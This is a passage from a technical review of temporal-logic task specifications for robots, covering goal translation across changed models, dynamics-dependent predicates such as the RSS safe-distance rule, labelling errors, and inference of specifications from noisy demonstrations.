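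De Blanc translates goals the way L∘h translates labels. The goal is a utility function U on the old states, and a map h from new states to old ones turns it into U∘h. Here, though, h may be uncertain and send a new state to a probability distribution over old ones.

The worked example is a corridor that the agent believes has four cells. The agent can move left or right, it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. The algorithm searches for h, and for a second map in the other direction, by measuring how well each model can simulate the other. It translates a state into the other model, predicts the effect of an action there, translates the result back and compares it with the direct prediction. It also compares the predicted sensor readings. In the best of ten runs, each end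 of the new corridor maps to the matching end of the old one. The middle cell maps to the old second cell with probability 0.503 and to the old third cell with probability 0.496. The right end keeps all the utility.

The right end is an easy case. If the task had been "reach the second cell", the middle cell of the new corridor would only half count as the second cell. A utility function can assign that cell 0.503, but an atomic proposition has to be true or false, so the designer would need either a cut-off or a formula that holds only with some probability.

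The method also relies on dynamics, since it matches states by what happens when the agent acts in them. Suppose a corridor has two side rooms that look the same and behave the same, and the task is to stay out of one of them. Swapping the two rooms in h leaves the score unchanged, so the algorithm can't determine which room the rule applies to. De Blanc presents the method as ad hoc and as requiring too much computation for large models.

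One alternative is to define the goal by the agent's sensor readings, which stay the same when its model changes, so a specification such as "never a red reading" needs no translation. But a robot could satisfy it by covering its camera. De Blanc rejects the approach for a similar reason: designers care about the outside world, and a signal is only a proxy for it.

### Propositions that contain dynamics

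The proof at the start of this section assumed that L stays fixed when the dynamics change, but for some propositions it can't. For example, "The battery holds enough charge to get back" may be true of a robot in still air but false in a headwind, even if the robot's position and charge are the same. A proposition contains dynamics if a change in δ alone can change its truth value at some state. The symbols that James and colleagues learn contain dynamics, since they stand for the conditions under which a skill will work and the states it leads to.

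Driving has a well-studied case. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, propose a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). One rule concerns the gap between a car and the car ahead. The gap is safe if the rear car can avoid a collision in the following worst case. The front car brakes as hard as the rules assume it can. The rear car speeds up during its response time, and then brakes at a guaranteed minimum rate until it stops. The smallest safe gap is

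d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)² / 2bᵣ − v_f² / 2b_f

or zero if this comes out negative. Here vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time, a is the rear car's greatest acceleration, bᵣ is its guaranteed braking and b_f is the front car's hardest braking. The first two terms are the distance that the rear car covers before it brakes, the next is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance.

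In this example, both cars travel at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with a response time of 1 second and a maximum acceleration of 2 m/s². The braking figures below are illustrative.

| Road | Rear car brakes at | Front car brakes at | Smallest safe gap | Is 45 m safe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 36.3 m | Yes |
| Wet, both cars brake half as hard | 3 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 51.7 m | No |
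| Wet, front car's figure left at its dry value | 3 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 76.7 m | No |

The positions, the speeds and the formula "always safe distance" are the same in every row. Rain changes only the dynamics, yet a trajectory that keeps a steady 45 metres satisfies the formula on a dry road and violates it on a wet one. A robot that still used the dry-road predicate in the rain would wrongly classify this trajectory as safe.

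A designer can restore the theorem by adding the road surface to the state. L then gives different labels to "45 metres, dry" and "45 metres, wet", and it no longer has to change with the weather. However, the labeller now has to estimate how slippery the road is, which is harder than measuring a gap. The designer can instead drop the predicate and write "always not collision", which contains no dynamics, but then the planner has to work out whether the car can stop in time. Under either option, some part of the system needs the wet-road braking figures.

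Designers accept the dynamics inside "safe distance" because, unlike "not collision", it replaces a prediction about the rest of the drive with a check at a single instant. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that starts at a safe distance, and brakes as the rule requires whenever the gap becomes unsafe, never hits the car in front, provided that car doesn't reverse or brake harder than assumed. They note that the parameters can differ for wet roads, ice and snow, and argue that regulators should set them. The choice involves a trade-off, because if the rule allows the front car unlimited braking, every car ahead counts as standing still and the safe gap on the dry road above grows to 61.3 metres.

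Later work on RSS has found these parameters hard to determine. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) separates quantities that describe the current situation from static ones that stay fixed throughout a scenario, and a change of environment can invalidate the static ones. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) finds that the wide range of driving conditions makes it difficult to guarantee safety while leaving the car enough freedom to drive. A review, *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021), lists varying road surfaces, slopes and uncertain perception among the factors that RSS has not taken into account. *SafeCast* (2025), a system that forecasts traffic movement, infers braking and acceleration limits from the past trajectories of nearby vehicles, so part of the predicate becomes a learned estimate with its own errors.

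The logic built on the predicates is much less sensitive to a change of environment. Lin, Illing and Althoff (2025) explain in *SanDRA* that each atomic proposition in formalised traffic rules typically stands for a function of the vehicles' states. Engineers can replace that function without changing the formula. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes dangerous driving scenarios with the RSS distance, and notes that its formulas would work equally well with another measure, such as time to collision. So the formula survives a change of road partly because it was written with everything that depends on the road inside the predicate.

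### How dynamics affect a labeller's errors

The dynamics of an environment affect how accurately a robot can estimate even a simple proposition such as "the agent is on lava". The labeller that makes the estimate is more reliable in some states than in others. Let ε(s) be its error rate in state s, and d(s) the share of time the robot spends in s. The average error rate is the sum of d(s)ε(s) over all states. The labeller determines ε, but d depends on the robot's policy and on the dynamics.

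Suppose engineers test a labeller in still air and find that it gets 1% of steps wrong, each independently of the others. Over 50 steps, the chance of at least one wrong label is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39.5%. Then a wind starts to blow and keeps pushing the robot towards the lava, where glare raises the error rate to 10%. If the robot spends half its steps there, the chance is 1 − 0.99²⁵ × 0.9²⁵, or 94.4%. Nobody has changed the labeller, the correct labels or the formula. (Real errors tend to come in clusters, which a later section takes up.)

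Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues make a similar argument about simulators. A simulator may predict the accident rate of one driving policy almost perfectly and still be wrong about the next, because the new policy occasionally performs an odd manoeuvre whose effect on human drivers nobody modelled. They are less worried about perception, which they think engineers can test offline against large sets of correctly labelled data. In a footnote they concede that a car's actions may change what it sees, but they say that adding altered examples to the data, known as data augmentation, can get around this. That seems right when engineers can guess which views the new conditions will bring, but less convincing for conditions that nobody expected.

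If the error rate is at most 1% in every state, the average can't exceed 1% under any dynamics, provided the states look the same as before. An average measured on one robot's travels could rise under different dynamics. But a bound for every state is much harder to establish, because there are few test images of rarely visited states.

A wrong label doesn't always lead to a wrong verdict on the trajectory. Suppose the overall error rate is again 1%, and each error flips exactly one of the four propositions (lava, water, drying and charger), with equal probability. The chance of a wrong verdict over 50 steps depends heavily on the formula and on what the robot did.

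| Formula | What the robot really does | Chance of a wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|
| always not lava | Never touches lava | 11.8% |
| eventually charger | Never reaches a charger | 11.8% |
| eventually charger | Sits on the charger from step 5 to the end | Practically 0 |
| not lava until charger | Avoids lava, then sits on the charger from step 5 to the end | 1.0% |

Errors about water and drying have no effect on any of these formulas. A single false "lava" violates "always not lava", and a single false "charger" satisfies "eventually charger". But when the robot sits on the charger for 46 steps, the labeller would have to miss it at every step for "eventually charger" to fail. In the last row, a false "lava" matters only during the first four steps, because the automaton never leaves *charged*. Under the windy conditions above, the figure for "always not lava" rises from 11.8% to 50.1%,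 so the labeller would wrongly mark half of all safe trajectories as violations.

### What transfer methods assume about labels

Published methods that claim to transfer temporal-logic tasks mostly do so between formulas, in an environment whose labels are already known. In *LTL-Transfer* (Liu, Shah and colleagues, 2022), an agent first learns policies for a set of training formulas. The algorithm splits these policies into skills and records which propositions hold while each skill runs and which hold when it finishes. Given a new formula, it builds the corresponding reward machine, deletes every transition that no stored skill can safely trigger, and searches the remaining transitions for a path to acceptance. The agent stops if there is no such path.

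In 19-by-19 Minecraft-like grids, the agent trained on 50 formulas and then completed more than 90% of 500 new ones without ever violating a safety constraint. This is strong evidence that skills can be reused across formulas. It is weak evidence about new environments, because Liu and colleagues make the labelling function part of the setting, and every skill's stopping condition depends on that function. The algorithm also estimates each skill's chance of success from each state by running the skill many times, and a wind would make those estimates inaccurate. Liu and colleagues also tested the method on a four-legged robot that fetched books and juice. In that test, the state already included the positions of the robot, the desks and the objects, and a fine-tuned object detector only had to find where to grip.

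Other methods partly relax the fixed vocabulary. *LTL2Action* (2021) leaves formulas with new propositions mainly to future work, though its preliminary experiments suggest that an agent can handle some of them if it receives a description of each proposition's features. *PlatoLTL* (Cloete, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2026) builds propositions from predicates with adjustable parameters, such as "the cube is at position x". One labelling function for the predicate covers every x, including positions not seen in training, but the vocabulary can grow only with new instances of predicates that already have a labelling function. In the paper's hardest environment, these propositions and a more informative training reward together raised success rates from near zero to between 75% and 97%.

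Guo, Işık and colleagues (2025), in *One Subgoal at a Time*, simplify what the agent sees to two channels, one for what it should reach and one for what it should avoid. This works if the agent senses every proposition in the same way, for instance with identical distance scanners for blue and green regions. They point out that, in the extreme case, an agent with only blue sensors can't learn to reach a green region whose position is random. Pannacci, Fanti and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization*, call the assumption of known labels unrealistic and have the agent learn them, as a later section describes. However, their test tasks differ from the training tasks only in the formula. The dynamics are the same and perception is equally difficult.

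A smaller group of methods does change the map. Azran and colleagues move walls, passengers and destinations around in six-by-six grids. Their agent receives a reward machine for each new map and a hint about which transition to aim for next. On the most complex tasks, it needed 23% to 42% less training than the next best method to reach an acceptable standard. All the reward machines use the same set of symbols, and the method assumes that a procedure for generating the machines is given.

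*Automaton Distillation* (Singireddy, Beckus and colleagues, 2023) transfers what an agent learns in a 7-by-7 grid to a separately generated 10-by-10 grid, in one case with added rivers that the agent must walk around. A "teacher" agent learns the task in the small grid. For each transition of the automaton, the algorithm averages the teacher's estimates of future reward, and a "student" in the large grid uses these averages as its initial estimates. The student relies on them less as it gains experience. The method assumes the same automaton in both grids, and a set of propositions and a labelling function for each. For cases where a labelling function is missing, the paper cites other work that finds one automatically.

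Their experiments also show that an automaton can mislead a planner when it is transferred without any information about the dynamics. In one game, the agent can finish by collecting either one diamond or ten pieces of gold. The diamond route has fewer automaton transitions, so a planner that uses only the automaton chooses it. But on that route the agent first has to gather 30 pieces of iron, which takes a long time and doesn't appear as separate transitions. The teacher's estimates correct the mistake because they reflect how long each route took in the small grid. They help only if the better route is the same in both grids, so this transfer depends partly on knowledge of the old dynamics.

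*Transfer of Temporal Logic Formulas in Reinforcement Learning* (Xu and Topcu, 2019) presents a method that, unusually, infers the target task's regions instead of taking them as given. In its example, a robot has to find a green region, stay there for at least 4 time units, and then reach a yellow region, all within 40 time units. In the target task, both regions are somewhere else and the stay is 5 units. The robot starts both tasks without knowing where the regions are. It tries each task many times, receiving a reward of 100 for success and −10 for failure, and from these results the algorithm infers a timed formula that includes the regions' boundaries. It recovered three of the four regions exactly and the fourth approximately. Because the two formulas have the same structure, the algorithm can match green with green and yellow with yellow, and reuse what the robot learned about acting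 in the first task. Across two case studies, tracking progress through the formula cut the experience needed by up to a factor of ten, and the reused knowledge cut it by up to another factor of ten. But the matching can start only after the robot has attempted the target task often enough to find the regions there.

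## What do wrong labels do to the specification that is inferred?

A demonstration can have a wrong verdict or a wrong label trace, and either error can occur without the other. Someone may put a failed run among the good ones, which makes the verdict wrong, or the labeller may report lava when the robot was on a plain tile, which makes the trace wrong.

Wrong verdicts do limited harm if they occur at random. Suppose each verdict is wrong with probability η, and a candidate formula misclassifies a share e of the traces. On average, the formula then disagrees with a share η + (1 − 2η)e of the recorded verdicts. If η is below one half, that share is smallest when e = 0, so the true formula has the lowest expected disagreement and can be identified from enough traces. *Analyzing Robustness of Angluin's L\* Algorithm in Presence of Noise* (Ye, Khmelnitsky and colleagues, 2023) cites a theorem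 by Dana Angluin and Philip Laird that gives a sufficient number of examples for any finite set of candidates. This number grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2η)², so raising η from 10% to 40% multiplies it by 16.

Ye and colleagues tested a method that learns from queries about whether particular traces are acceptable, using several hundred random automata. They flipped some answers at random, or replaced random symbols in a trace before answering. In both cases, the learned automaton was very often closer to the original than the noisy answers were. But a learner with a fixed set of demonstrations can't make queries, and wrong labels in those demonstrations can make it prefer a false formula.

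### A worked example with false lava readings

Suppose the task is "never lava" and the learner has two candidates, "never lava" and "eventually charger". An agent acting at random satisfies "never lava" with probability r = 0.3 and "eventually charger" with probability r = 0.5. Every demonstration lasts 20 steps, avoids the lava and reaches a charger. With correct labels, the demonstrations' satisfaction rate d is 1 for both candidates, and the score of Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues reduces to ln(1/r). "Never lava" scores 1.20 and "eventually charger" scores 0.69, so the learner chooses the correct formula.

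Now suppose the labeller reports lava on 2% of the steps where there is none, independently at each step, and makes no other mistakes. A demonstration looks free of lava only if all 20 readings are right, which has probability 0.98²⁰ = 0.668. About a third of the correct demonstrations therefore seem to break the rule. With d = 0.668, the score of "never lava" is

0.668 · ln(0.668/0.3) + 0.332 · ln(0.332/0.7) = 0.534 − 0.248 = 0.29

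The false readings don't affect "eventually charger", which keeps its score of 0.69 and wins.

This calculation takes r from the true map, so it compares demonstrations seen through a faulty labeller with random behaviour seen through a perfect one. If the random runs go through the same labeller, they look free of lava with probability 0.3 × 0.668 = 0.200, and the score becomes

0.668 · ln(0.668/0.200) + 0.332 · ln(0.332/0.800) = 0.804 − 0.292 = 0.51

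The comparison is now fairer, but "never lava" still ranks below the other candidate. At 20 steps, the two candidates tie at a false-detection rate of only about 0.7% if r comes from the true map, or about 1.1% if r comes from the faulty labeller.

More demonstrations make it less likely that the true formula is inferred. With r taken from the true map, the true formula is inferred only if at least 87% of the demonstrations appear to satisfy it, and a large sample is less likely than a small one to reach that share by chance.

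| Demonstrations | Chance that "never lava" wins |
|---|---|
| 1 | 67% |
| 5 | 13% |
| 20 | 2% |
| 100 | Below 0.01% |

A larger sample averages out the scatter in d, but d settles at 0.668 rather than 1. The score allows the demonstrator to fail at some rate but doesn't account for wrong labels, so it can't distinguish a demonstrator who steps in lava a third of the time from a careful one recorded by a faulty camera.

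Missed detections would do less damage here. The demonstrations contain no lava to miss, so d stays at 1. If the labeller overlooked the lava in a tenth of the random runs that touch it, r would rise to 0.37 and the score would fall only to 0.99. For "eventually charger", missed detections are the more damaging error, because a missed charger can make a successful demonstration look like a failure.

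One remedy is to label each moment several times and take the majority label. If three readings are independent, their majority is wrong about 0.12% of the time, which raises d to 0.977 and the score of "never lava" to 1.07. These figures don't apply to three passes of the same classifier over the same image, because those readings are not independent.

Another remedy is to include the labeller in the model of the data. If demonstrators always succeed, a trace without a lava reading favours the true formula over its rival by a factor of 0.5/0.3, or 5/3, and the factor for a trace with a lava reading is 5w/3, where w is the share of random runs with that trace that really stayed off the lava. If w is above roughly 0.22, more demonstrations favour the true formula in the long run. So random labelling errors can average out, but the learner has to know something about how the labeller fails.

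### Allowing each trace a few corrections

Fahim and colleagues give the learner a limit on the number of errors instead of a full model of the labeller. A trace can be written as a grid of true and false entries, one for each proposition at each moment. The Hamming distance between two traces of the same length is the number of entries on which they differ. The method groups each observed trace with all the traces within distance k of it. For the two-step trace {a}, {b} and k = 1, the group contains the trace itself and the four traces that differ from it in one entry.

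The learner then looks for the smallest formula that fits every group. A good demonstration's group fits if at least one of its traces satisfies the formula, and a bad demonstration's group fits if at least one of its traces violates it. A demonstration of "never lava" with one false lava reading no longer counts against the formula, because its group includes the trace without that reading.

To carry out the search, Fahim and colleagues use true-or-false variables to describe every possible formula up to a given size. Other variables select members of the groups, and every selected member must fit the formula. A solver minimises the share of groups with no selected member, which must not exceed a set threshold. This is a pseudo-Boolean optimisation, which minimises a numerical function of true-or-false variables.

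Tests of the method used traces from known formulas, with some entries altered. One set of tests used an air-conditioning system with the rule "always, if the room is hot and occupied, the AC is on at the next step". The baselines were Flie, an earlier learner that tolerates wrong verdicts but assumes correct traces, and a version of Flie that lets a user require certain propositions in the formula.

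| True formula | Flie | Flie with required propositions | Method with groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AC rule, with errors in "hot" | eventually AC, but not now | always, if AC then occupied | always, if AC then occupied |
| The AC rule, with errors in "AC" | not hot until hot at the next step | always, if AC then eventually occupied | always, if AC then occupied |
| always, if y then always x | not y | if y now, then always x | always, if y then x |
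| always not x | always x | not x | not x |
| eventually x | x | x | x |

The method with groups didn't recover the true formula in any of the ten tests. Its usual answer for the air conditioner was that the AC being on implies that someone is there, which reverses the rule, as Fahim and colleagues acknowledge. The formula "always not x" has the same form as "never lava". Flie returned its opposite, and the other two learners returned "not x", which restricts only the first moment, so a robot with that formula could enter the lava on its second step.

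Fahim and colleagues judge by inspection how close a formula is to the truth. They call their results preliminary and plan to develop a formal measure. Their formulas look closer to the truth than Flie's, but much of the improvement comes from requiring certain propositions. When "hot" was the unreliable reading, Flie found the same formula with that requirement alone. The groups also slowed the search, which took up to 73 seconds, compared with 8 for Flie.

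The inferred formula may be too simple. Increasing k adds members to every group, so any formula that was acceptable before is still acceptable, and the smallest acceptable formula can only stay the same size or shrink. The groups keep the true formula from being rejected, but they also make simpler, incorrect formulas acceptable.

The method also requires a known k and assumes that each group contains the true trace. For the labeller with 2% false lava readings, k = 1 is enough to include the true trace for 94% of 20-step traces, but only 9% of 200-step traces, where the expected number of errors is four. Larger values of k take much more computation because the groups grow quickly. With four propositions and 20 steps, a group has 81 members for k = 1 and about 1.67 million for k = 4. No value of k lets the learner distinguish a false lava reading from a real one-step visit to lava, since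 both differ by one flip from a trace without lava.

Hamming distance gives every flipped entry the same weight, although a single entry can sometimes change the whole task. Nodari and Cerutti (2023) show this in *Assessing the Robustness of Intelligence-Driven Reinforcement Learning*. Their agents have correct, hand-written reward machines, so the experiments test acting on wrong labels and involve no inference of a machine. In CookieWorld, an agent presses a button and then looks for a cookie that appears in one of two rooms. In SymbolWorld, the agent sees a symbol, sometimes with an arrow, and has to go to the matching symbol in the right room. Nodari and Cerutti trained ten agents in each world without noise, then altered the labels with a given probability at each step by removing or replacing one proposition.

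| Steps with an altered label | Success in CookieWorld | Success in SymbolWorld |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 5% | 92% | 99% |
| 30% | 61% | 97% |
| 50% | 45% | 93% |

SymbolWorld appears robust to wrong labels, partly because a random replacement is seldom another valid instruction. In every failure, the agent went to the wrong symbol. If the first reading of the instruction is mistaken for another valid one, the reward machine moves to the state for a different task, and later correct labels don't bring it back. The same error in a demonstration would make the expert seem to read one instruction and follow another. Whether that affects inference depends on how many of the other demonstrations show the correct pairing.

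### Learning from weighted guesses about the trace

*Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (Parać, Nodari et al., 2024) gives the learner a model of its sensors. Its method, Prob-IRM, learns a reward machine from an agent's own attempts at a task instead of an expert's demonstrations. The verdict on each attempt (succeeded, failed or unfinished) is always correct, so only the label traces contain errors.

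Each sensor has a known chance of detecting its proposition when it is true and of not detecting it when it is false. Prob-IRM uses Bayes' rule to turn each reading into a probability that the proposition is true. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, a 2026 extension of the work, gives the example of an office with 108 cells, two of which have a coffee machine. When a sensor that is right 99% of the time reports coffee, the probability that there is coffee is only 0.65, because a large share of the detections come from the 106 cells without a machine.

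Each sequence of readings thus becomes a sequence of probabilities. For each sequence, the method draws ten possible label traces by tossing a weighted coin for every proposition at every step. It removes empty labels and immediate repetitions, then passes the traces as examples to an inductive logic programming system, which searches for a short set of logical rules that accounts for them. The penalty for getting an example wrong increases with the number of times the coin tosses produced it. The method chooses the machine with the lowest total of rule length and penalties. A false reading tends to appear in few of the drawn traces, so the system can ignore those traces with little penalty.

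The agent trains with the current machine and tracks the probability of each of the machine's states. If these probabilities disagree too much with the known outcomes of the agent's attempts, the method learns a new machine. It also adds examples generated from the previous machine, since valid but rare behaviour would otherwise look like noise.

A method that can discard rare traces as errors can still discard a legitimate second way to do the task, as a small case in the 2026 paper illustrates. The task is to visit either A or B. An extra transition in the machine carries a penalty of 6, and the penalties for ignoring visits add up to 10. After one visit to each, ignoring the visit to B carries a penalty of 5, so the program keeps a machine that accepts only A. Once B has more visits than A, the program may prefer one that accepts only B, and the learner can switch back and forth indefinitely.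 According to the paper, this is unlikely in practice because each switch needs more new attempts than the last.

The main experiments used two worlds. In OfficeWorld, a 12-by-9 grid, the agent fetches coffee, fetches coffee and mail, or visits four places in order. In WaterWorld, it steers a ball so as to touch moving balls of certain colours, mostly in a fixed order. Only the sensors for the first thing the agent needed were noisy, with confidence levels of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8. Prob-IRM solved all six tasks at 1.0 and 0.9. At 0.8 it did worse on the four-place task, because of one particularly difficult set of maps, and solved the others. ISA, a learner that takes every reading as correct, solved the three OfficeWorld tasks without noise but did much worse with it, and never converged on the four-place task. (ISA also failed on the longest WaterWorld task without noise, because its learning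 program ran out of time, so that result says nothing about noisy labels.)

The sensors are less noisy than the confidence levels may suggest. A confidence of 0.8 means that a detection has an 80% chance of being real. Because coffee is in only 2 of 108 cells, a sensor must be right about 99.5% of the time to reach that level. Cameras in the field could easily be less accurate. In a further test with classifiers trained on data from 1,000 random episodes, the agent's performance on the coffee task stayed below the optimum, even when it had a perfect hand-written machine.

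Longer tasks are harder to learn. With every sensor's confidence at 0.8, agents did well on sequences of up to three places, began to struggle at four and mostly failed at five. The paper's explanation is that an error-free successful trace becomes less likely as the sequence gets longer. If each required detection has an independent 0.8 chance of appearing in a sampled trace, all the detections appear in 51% of traces for a three-place sequence and 33% for a five-place one. At a confidence of 0.5, the figure for five places falls to about 3%.

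Noise can also change which machine the agent learns. In a coffee task where all the relevant sensors were noisy, the learned machine did better than the hand-written one. With the hand-written machine, small chances of false coffee and office readings added up until the agent wrongly concluded that it had finished. The learned machine's transitions slowed this down. The learned machine therefore partly reflects the sensors it was learned with, and it may not be the best one for a robot with different sensors.

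### Errors that repeat

All these methods work best when errors are scattered. Suppose sunlight falls on one plain tile that half of the demonstrations cross, and the labeller always labels it as lava. The true formula, "never lava", then has a satisfaction rate of 0.5 and a score of 0.09, whether there are ten demonstrations or ten thousand. If every demonstration crosses the tile, the rate is 0, and the true formula is excluded because Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues rule out candidates that do worse than chance.

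Demonstrations from other environments can help, because an error that is systematic in one environment can be random across environments. If glare spoils every demonstration in one environment out of ten, and the random rates are the same everywhere, "never lava" scores 0.79 over the whole set and beats "eventually charger". If a detector mistakes red carpet for lava and all the buildings have red carpet, its errors won't average out this way.

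Prob-IRM has a related weakness, because it treats repeated readings as independent evidence. An agent that waits three steps on a cell where the sensor gives coffee a probability of 0.65 learns nothing new by waiting if the sensor's error depends on the cell. Yet 96% of the traces drawn from those three readings would contain coffee at least once. The 2026 paper describes the same effect on the agent's belief about its progress and reports little practical impact in its experiments. But those experiments mostly drew sensor errors at random, so they don't test a sensor that is always wrong about the same place.

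Ye and colleagues also tested errors that follow a pattern. They combined the original automaton with a fixed rule based on counting symbols, and the learned automaton was closer to the corrupted system than to the original. They explain the contrast with random noise by saying that random errors almost surely have no structure that a finite automaton could reproduce. A learner that looks for patterns will leave out random errors but learn patterned ones as if they were part of the task.

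Regularities in the environment can mislead a learner even when every label is correct. If the only way to the office leads through the coffee room, Prob-IRM would learn "reach the office" and omit the coffee, because every trace that reaches the office contains coffee. In a building with another route to the office, the learned machine would reward an agent that arrives without coffee. According to the 2026 paper, noise might accidentally help by breaking the link between the office and coffee.

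The hardest error to detect is a consistent exchange of labels. If the labeller always reports lava as water and water as lava, demonstrations of "never lava" produce the formula "never water", with the same score the true formula would get under correct labels. A robot that uses this formula with the same labeller still avoids lava. If an engineer then installs a correct labeller for a new site and keeps the formula, the robot will avoid water and may drive into lava.

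## Can the propositions be learned from the demonstrations?

The methods for coping with wrong labels all start from a fixed vocabulary and an existing labeller. A more ambitious learner would infer both the propositions and the formula from the same demonstrations. How much it can learn depends on what the designer supplies. Some methods are given every label. Others are given the kind of region each proposition covers, such as a box, but not its boundaries. A few start with no vocabulary. A method given fewer labels needs more information about something else, usually the environment.

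### Learning with every label supplied

*Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Shah, Kamath and colleagues, 2019) assumes a known labelling function, so the learner receives each demonstration as a correct label trace. The formulas join three kinds of requirement with "and": conditions that must always hold, subtasks the agent must eventually complete, and orderings between subtasks. The designer lists the candidates for each kind, and the learner selects which to include in the formula.

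The learner uses Bayes' rule, which combines how plausible a formula is beforehand with how well it explains the demonstrations. Calculating the second part properly would require knowledge of the dynamics and a model of the demonstrator. Shah and colleagues replace both with a rule that depends only on the formula. Each extra requirement that a demonstration satisfies doubles its probability, and a demonstration that violates the formula gets a probability near zero. Suppose five people set a table and all happen to put the fork down before the plate. The evidence then favours requiring that order by 32 to 1, before the prior counts against it.

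The inferred formulas were more than 90% similar to the true ones in a synthetic domain and in a real table-setting task. In a third test, on air-combat exercises, the model's assessments agreed well with those of an expert acting as commander. The method does not need the dynamics because someone has already supplied complete, correct labels.

### Regions with unknown edges

In *Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020) give their learner unlabelled trajectories. They fix the number of propositions and the type of region in which each one is true, but not the region's size or position. This separates the formula's structure, such as "visit p₁ before p₂", from its region parameters, such as the edges of the box where p₁ is true. On any one map, the region parameters determine the labelling function.

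All the demonstrations succeed, because asking people for bad examples, such as spilling drinks or crashing robots, can be unsafe. Instead of using labels and bad examples, Chou and colleagues assume that the demonstrator keeps some quantity low, such as path length, while satisfying the formula. A detour then suggests that there was something to visit or avoid.

A detour can show where an edge is. Suppose a demonstrator moves a point from (0, 0) to (4, 0) in two pushes, minimizing the sum of their squared lengths. Without the box described next, the point would stop halfway, at (2, 0). The task requires the point to be inside a box after the first push, and the demonstrator stops it at (2, 1). Stopping slightly lower would have made the sum smaller, so the lower edge of the box must be at height 1.

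The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which a locally optimal trajectory has to satisfy, turn this argument into equations. Each constraint gets a multiplier, which works like a force. It can't be negative, and it is zero unless the trajectory touches that constraint's boundary. The multipliers must balance the slope of the cost. If the point stops at height y, the vertical part of the cost is 2y², with slope 4y. At y = 1 the slope is 4, so the multiplier for the lower edge must be at least 4, which is possible only if the edge passes through the point. When demonstrators are imperfect, Chou and colleagues penalise an imbalance instead of forbidding it.

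The demonstration constrains the other three edges much less. The top of the box could be at height 1.1 or 100. Chou and colleagues therefore keep only the conclusions on which all boxes consistent with the demonstration agree. Here, every consistent box contains (2, 1) and excludes everything below height 1, and the remaining points are left undecided. To check a point, a solver looks for a consistent box that excludes it. If there is none, the point is certainly inside.

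Their conservativeness theorem states that every point the method guarantees to be inside or outside a region really is. It requires a known structure and cost, locally optimal demonstrations, and a true region of the assumed type. The true region is then one of the consistent ones, so whatever holds for all of them holds for it. The theorem doesn't cover a formula whose structure the learner had to guess.

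It also relies on a correct model of how things move. Suppose a gust adds 2 units of upward movement to the first push. Stopping at (2, 1) is then optimal even without a box, because it splits the correction for the gust between the two pushes. The real box could reach down to height −1, but a learner whose model omits the gust would still guarantee that everything below height 1 is outside the box.

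The mistake is more dangerous when the region must be avoided. The same learner would attribute the detour to lava below the point, with its upper edge at height 1, and would guarantee that everything higher is free of lava, even though the real lava could be at height 2. So although a formula can leave out the dynamics, anyone who learns its propositions this way needs the dynamics to locate the lava.

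The cost assumption does help where it holds. Chou and colleagues compared their KKT method with TeLEx, an earlier learner that looks for regions that fit the demonstrations tightly. In a small problem with a known formula and one partly unknown box, the KKT method recovered the true box, while TeLEx found different boxes depending on where its search began.

### Ruling out formulas with cheaper trajectories

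Local optimality alone can't determine the structure of the formula, because a formula that is always true fits every demonstration. Chou and colleagues therefore test each candidate formula by searching for a trajectory that satisfies it at a lower cost than the demonstration.

In the six-tile world, suppose the demonstrator tries to minimize the number of moves and takes the safe four-move route to the charger. The candidate formula "eventually charger" also accepts the two-move route across the lava. An optimal demonstrator with that task would have taken the shorter route, so the candidate must be missing a requirement. The learner adds the lava route to its set of bad examples and looks for the shortest formula that accepts the demonstrations and rejects the bad examples. It repeats this until it can't find a shorter route that the formula accepts.

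Demonstrators are rarely optimal, so the method allows each demonstration to have a cost of up to 1 + δ times the optimum. A trajectory rules out a candidate only if its cost is less than the demonstration's cost divided by 1 + δ. With δ = 0.7, that limit is 2.35 moves, and the lava route still rules out "eventually charger", but with δ = 1 the limit is 2 and the route no longer does. The designer therefore has to know roughly how far from optimal the demonstrator is. Chou and colleagues suggest estimating δ from repeated demonstrations.

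If the planner always finds a lower-cost trajectory when one exists, the method returns the shortest formula that makes every demonstration optimal, provided the grammar contains one. The planner used for complicated nonlinear systems isn't guaranteed to find such a trajectory. The method also includes a quicker local test, called spec-optimality, which rejects a formula if the demonstrator visited or avoided a region in a way that raised the trajectory's cost and the formula didn't require it. For example, the test rejects "visit A or B" if the demonstrator visited both and skipping one would have lowered the cost.

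### Coffee, a robot arm and a quadrotor

The first of three main experiments tests whether the structure of a formula can be shared between maps. A simulated point robot has to go to a mug, then a coffee machine, then a goal, while avoiding two obstacles. The mug, the machine and the obstacles are in different places on each floor map, and the method is given all their regions. From one demonstration, it learned to avoid the obstacles, visit the mug before the coffee machine, and reach both the machine and the goal. But it didn't learn that the machine comes before the goal. On the demonstration's map, the optimal route reaches the machine first anyway, so the demonstration would look the same with or without the rule.

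A demonstration on another map supplied the missing rule. On that map, the robot doubled back to the coffee machine before going to the goal, although visiting the goal first would have been more efficient. The first candidate formula allowed any order, and the planner found the more efficient route under it. The next candidate was the true formula, which Chou and colleagues then used to plan a route on a new map. This is direct evidence that the structure can transfer, though it comes from a single small task. It doesn't show whether learned propositions transfer, because the learner was given the correct regions for every map.

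The second experiment used a model of a seven-jointed robot arm that prepares a drink. The arm has to press a button on a faucet, grasp a cup and then keep the cup within a range of angles while taking it to a customer. The learner had two human demonstrations, recorded in virtual reality, and approximate regions of the kind a vision system might supply, which it could adjust only slightly. The vocabulary also contained two distractors, a second cup and a region where the robot could hand over the drink.

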